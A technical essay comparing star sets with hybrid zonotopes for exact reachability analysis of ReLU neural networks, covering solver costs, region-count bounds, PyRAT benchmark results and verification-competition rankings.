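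In a control loop, a list of stars can be a much smaller description than a single hybrid zonotope. After five steps of Ortiz and colleagues' predictive-control example, eight stars with two variables each describe the same set as a hybrid zonotope with 60 binary factors and 190 equations. The hybrid zonotope's description grows at every step, while the number of stars increases only when a set crosses a switching boundary.

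### When the searching happens

Building the list takes at most 66,320 LPs, because there are never more than 829 stars at once and each star requires two LPs per neuron. The same limit applies to a search of the hybrid zonotope's nonempty leaves. The LPs for stars are tiny, with two variables and a few dozen inequalities. *NNV* (2020) presents a version of the exact algorithm that uses even fewer LPs.

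The algorithm splits stars only at unstable neurons, so it never creates an empty star or examines a pattern that begins with an impossible combination. The hybrid zonotope's equations also rule out these patterns, but the solver must identify them separately for each query unless it has a saved list of nonempty leaves.

To find the network's largest output from the list, a program solves one small LP for each of the 829 stars and takes the largest result. With the hybrid zonotope, the solver works on a single MILP with 40 binary factors. If it has already found an input with output 1.9 and the relaxation of some branch cannot exceed 1.8, it skips that branch, however many facets the branch contains. It may finish after far fewer than 829 cases. But if the pre-activation bounds are loose, it may have to examine more cases than there are facets, because it also solves relaxations for partly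 fixed patterns.

Star algorithms can skip branches too when they only have to answer one safety question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes nnenum, a star-based tool that combines exact analysis with several levels of over-approximation. If an over-approximation proves a branch safe, the tool doesn't need to split it further. A program can also discard each star after checking it, so it doesn't have to hold the whole list in memory. Used this way, the star method resembles the branching search inside a MILP solver, and the two methods differ most when the user wants to keep the reachable set.

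Reach-HZ, the algorithm of Zhang and Xu, requires searching at both stages, since it solves MILPs during construction and again for every later question.

### What the finished set is good for

Once the list exists, answering each further question takes only one LP per star, and the LPs can run in parallel. The list also allows calculations that a MILP solver does not perform directly. For example, to find what fraction of the input square leads to an output above 1.5, a program can cut each star at that output, compute the area of the inputs that remain, add up the areas and divide by the area of the square.

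Both methods can also find every input that violates a specification. NNV's exact mode constructs this set from stars and can plot it. A hybrid zonotope gives the same set after one intersection, but plotting it requires searching for the nonempty leaves.

A list of stars, like a stored hybrid zonotope, can be reused when the input set changes, provided every star keeps the rows that describe the input. A program can intersect each of the 829 stars with the new input set and delete any that become empty.

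Hybrid zonotopes are better suited to combining sets than lists of stars are. If the unsafe region consists of ten polytopes, a list of 829 stars requires 8,290 pairwise checks. A hybrid zonotope needs only about ten more binary factors to describe the unsafe region, for a total of 50. If the output feeds a second network with 40 neurons, each of the 829 stars must pass through it and may split again, while the hybrid zonotope gains 160 continuous factors, 40 binary factors and 120 equations. These figures measure only problem size, and the larger MILP can still take much longer to solve.

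### How many pieces there can be

For a single layer, geometry limits the number of pieces. Each of $N$ neurons switches along a hyperplane in the $n$-dimensional input space. Let $r(N, n)$ be the largest number of regions that $N$ hyperplanes can create. The first $N-1$ hyperplanes cut the last one into at most $r(N-1, n-1)$ parts, and each part divides one existing region in two. So

$$r(N, n) = r(N-1, n) + r(N-1, n-1), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r(N, n) = \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{N}{j}.$$

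With 40 neurons and two inputs, the limit is $1 + 40 + 780 = 821$. Each additional input raises this limit sharply but adds only one continuous factor to the hybrid zonotope.

| Inputs to a layer of 40 neurons | Most possible pieces | Continuous factors | Binary factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 821 | 162 | 40 |
| 5 | 760,099 | 165 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,221,246,132 | 170 | 40 |
| 40 | $2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 200 | 40 |

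The example network has three hidden layers and 829 pieces, slightly more than the limit for one layer with the same number of neurons. This is possible because the boundary of a neuron in a later layer bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron, so it can pass through more regions than a straight line could.

Multiplying the limits of several layers gives an upper bound on the total number of regions. The first layer can create at most 211 regions, and each of the next two can divide every region into at most 56, so the bound is $211 \times 56 \times 56 = 661{,}696$, about 800 times the actual number. Such a bound can rule out an explosion in the number of regions but estimates it poorly.

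With a fixed number of inputs and layers, the bound is polynomial in the number of neurons per layer, so the list stays manageable for small networks with few inputs. The list is also short when few neurons are unstable, as in Ortiz and colleagues' digit classifier, which has 784 inputs but only ten hidden neurons. The gap becomes exponential when many inputs vary independently and each can switch its own neurons, as with the $k$ separate L-shapes that need $2^k$ stars. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of layers.

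In their introduction, Ortiz and colleagues write that with stars, as with Reach-HZ, the number of binary variables in the mixed-integer program grows exponentially. This is incorrect for stars, which have no binary variables, though the number of stars can grow exponentially. The remark would be true if someone united all the stars in one hybrid zonotope with a binary factor for each star. For the example network, that would take 829 binary factors instead of 40.

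### Hybrid zonotopes in PyRAT

No published test seems to compare hybrid zonotopes directly with NNV's exact mode or nnenum on a shared set of networks such as ACAS Xu. Siefert and colleagues included NNV in their pendulum test, but the nonlinear dynamics forced both methods to over-approximate. Zhang and Xu compared Reach-HZ with Reach-CZ, but only on very small networks and without the compact encoding.

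The closest evidence comes from PyRAT, which the French research organization CEA develops. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* compares hybrid zonotopes built from ReLU graphs with constrained zonotopes, using one processor thread. One constrained-zonotope version repeatedly picks an unstable neuron and analyzes its active and inactive cases separately, much as a star algorithm does. Unlike an exact star algorithm, it encloses the remaining unstable neurons in a relaxation, so it can settle a case without splitting every unstable neuron. Another version splits the input box into smaller boxes.

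The table shows how many properties each version settled, either by proving the property or by finding a violation, and the total time in seconds.

| Benchmark | Properties | Hybrid zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes, splitting at neurons | Constrained zonotopes, splitting the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooring lines | 4 | 4 in 6 s | 4 in 95 s | 4 in 140 s |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 11 in 3,182 s | 19 in 2,521 s | 60 in 192 s |
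| ACAS Xu | 186 | 36 in 18,184 s | 125 in 11,022 s | 185 in 2,921 s |
| CIFAR-100 images | 100 | none | 44 in 6,277 s | 20 in 8,216 s |

The mooring-line network detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. It has seven inputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons, and between 60% and 100% of the neurons were unstable. On this network, hybrid zonotopes were about 15 times as fast as splitting at neurons, which required between 253 and 1,067 separate analyses per property. The hybrid zonotope method took six seconds, most of it in the MILP solver.

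On the two larger control benchmarks, hybrid zonotopes did little or no better than much simpler methods. For LinearizeNN, a set of networks for steering an aircraft on a taxiway, they settled only one more property than constrained zonotopes without splitting, which took 52 seconds. For ACAS Xu, they settled 36 properties, 19 fewer than constrained zonotopes without splitting. Of those 36, 14 were violations. Ordinary zonotopes without splitting found 13 violations, so most of the 14 probably came from the search for counterexamples that PyRAT runs first.

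In tests by PyRAT's developers, hybrid zonotopes succeeded with 75 hidden neurons and mostly failed on ACAS Xu networks, which have 300. The developers explain that as the number of unstable neurons grows, the MILP becomes too large to solve within the time limit, which was 116 seconds per property for ACAS Xu. They are considering ways to extend the method beyond small networks, but they don't give a maximum size.

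The number of neurons alone does not determine how hard the MILP is. The 240-neuron layer that Chung and Kousik checked in a third of a second can create at most 28,921 regions, because it has only two inputs. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons, which allow up to 2,369,936 regions. However, the first layer of the mooring-line network allows up to 726,206, and its MILPs were easy to solve. The maximum number of regions is therefore only a rough guide to a solver's running time.

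### Star tools in the verification competition

The 2025 competition used many of the same benchmarks and included both star tools. The table shows how many instances each tool solved on four of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | nnenum | NNV | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 110 | 185 | 186 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 60 | 41 | 60 | 60 |
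| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 32 | 32 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 100 | 44 | 18 | 59 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the star tools did far better than PyRAT's hybrid zonotopes, which settled 36 and 11 properties. But the conditions were different. The competition ran nnenum on a machine with 64 virtual processors, and the properties vary slightly between runs because the organizers perturb them at random. The star tools also combined several methods. NNV, for example, looks for counterexamples by simulation, then tries over-approximations, and uses exact analysis last. The results show that stars can be the core of a successful tool for such networks, but they do not isolate the effect of exact stars.

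PyRAT's results in this table do not measure hybrid zonotopes either. The team's description of its entry, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, mentions splitting the inputs for small networks and splitting at neurons for larger ones, but not hybrid zonotopes.

SAT ReLU is a benchmark made from random logical formulas. Each network has one hidden layer and one input per logical variable, and a violation exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ assignments. Of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, nnenum proved nine, NNV proved two, and α,β-CROWN proved all 50. Such problems are difficult for methods that must examine a large share of the pieces separately. There are no published results for hybrid zonotopes on this benchmark.

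TLLVerifyBench shows that a network with few inputs can still produce a long list of stars. Its networks have only two inputs but between 17,000 and 67 million parameters. The star tools found all 17 violations, but of the 15 properties that hold, nnenum proved one and NNV none.

Neither kind of exact set can handle large image classifiers. PyRAT's hybrid zonotopes timed out on all 100 CIFAR-100 properties, and nnenum has no result on that benchmark in the competition. NNV reported 190 of 200 instances as verified, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with a counterexample. These answers probably came from NNV's probabilistic mode.

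In the 2026 competition, PyRAT placed third, NNV fifth and nnenum eleventh among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list. A tool's overall place also depends on how many benchmarks it supports. In 2025, nnenum had a perfect result on ACAS Xu but placed sixth of seven, partly because it entered only 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, won both competitions, and Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools are converging on its approach. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming with tight bounds for the neurons, much as a verifier based on hybrid zonotopes would.

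### Choosing between them

Stars are the better choice when the network has few inputs and the user wants to examine individual pieces, for example to plot the reachable set, measure the unsafe part of the input region or find the control law that applies in each region. They also suit computers with many processors, and they work well for answering hundreds of questions about one fixed set, because each question needs only LPs.

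Hybrid zonotopes suit a small network with too many pieces to list but whose safety can be checked by solving one or a few MILPs, as in the mooring-line test. They are also convenient when the reachable set is an intermediate step, as in backward reachability, because a program can combine non-convex sets without listing their pieces and postpone the search until there is a specific question.

A program can switch between the two representations. In the predictive-control example, it could search the hybrid zonotope once after the fifth step, replace it with the eight stars and continue. If a later calculation needs a single object, the program can unite those eight stars using eight binary factors instead of 60. This works as long as the number of nonempty leaves stays small. For a single yes-or-no question about a large network, a verifier such as α,β-CROWN is more practical than either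 representation.
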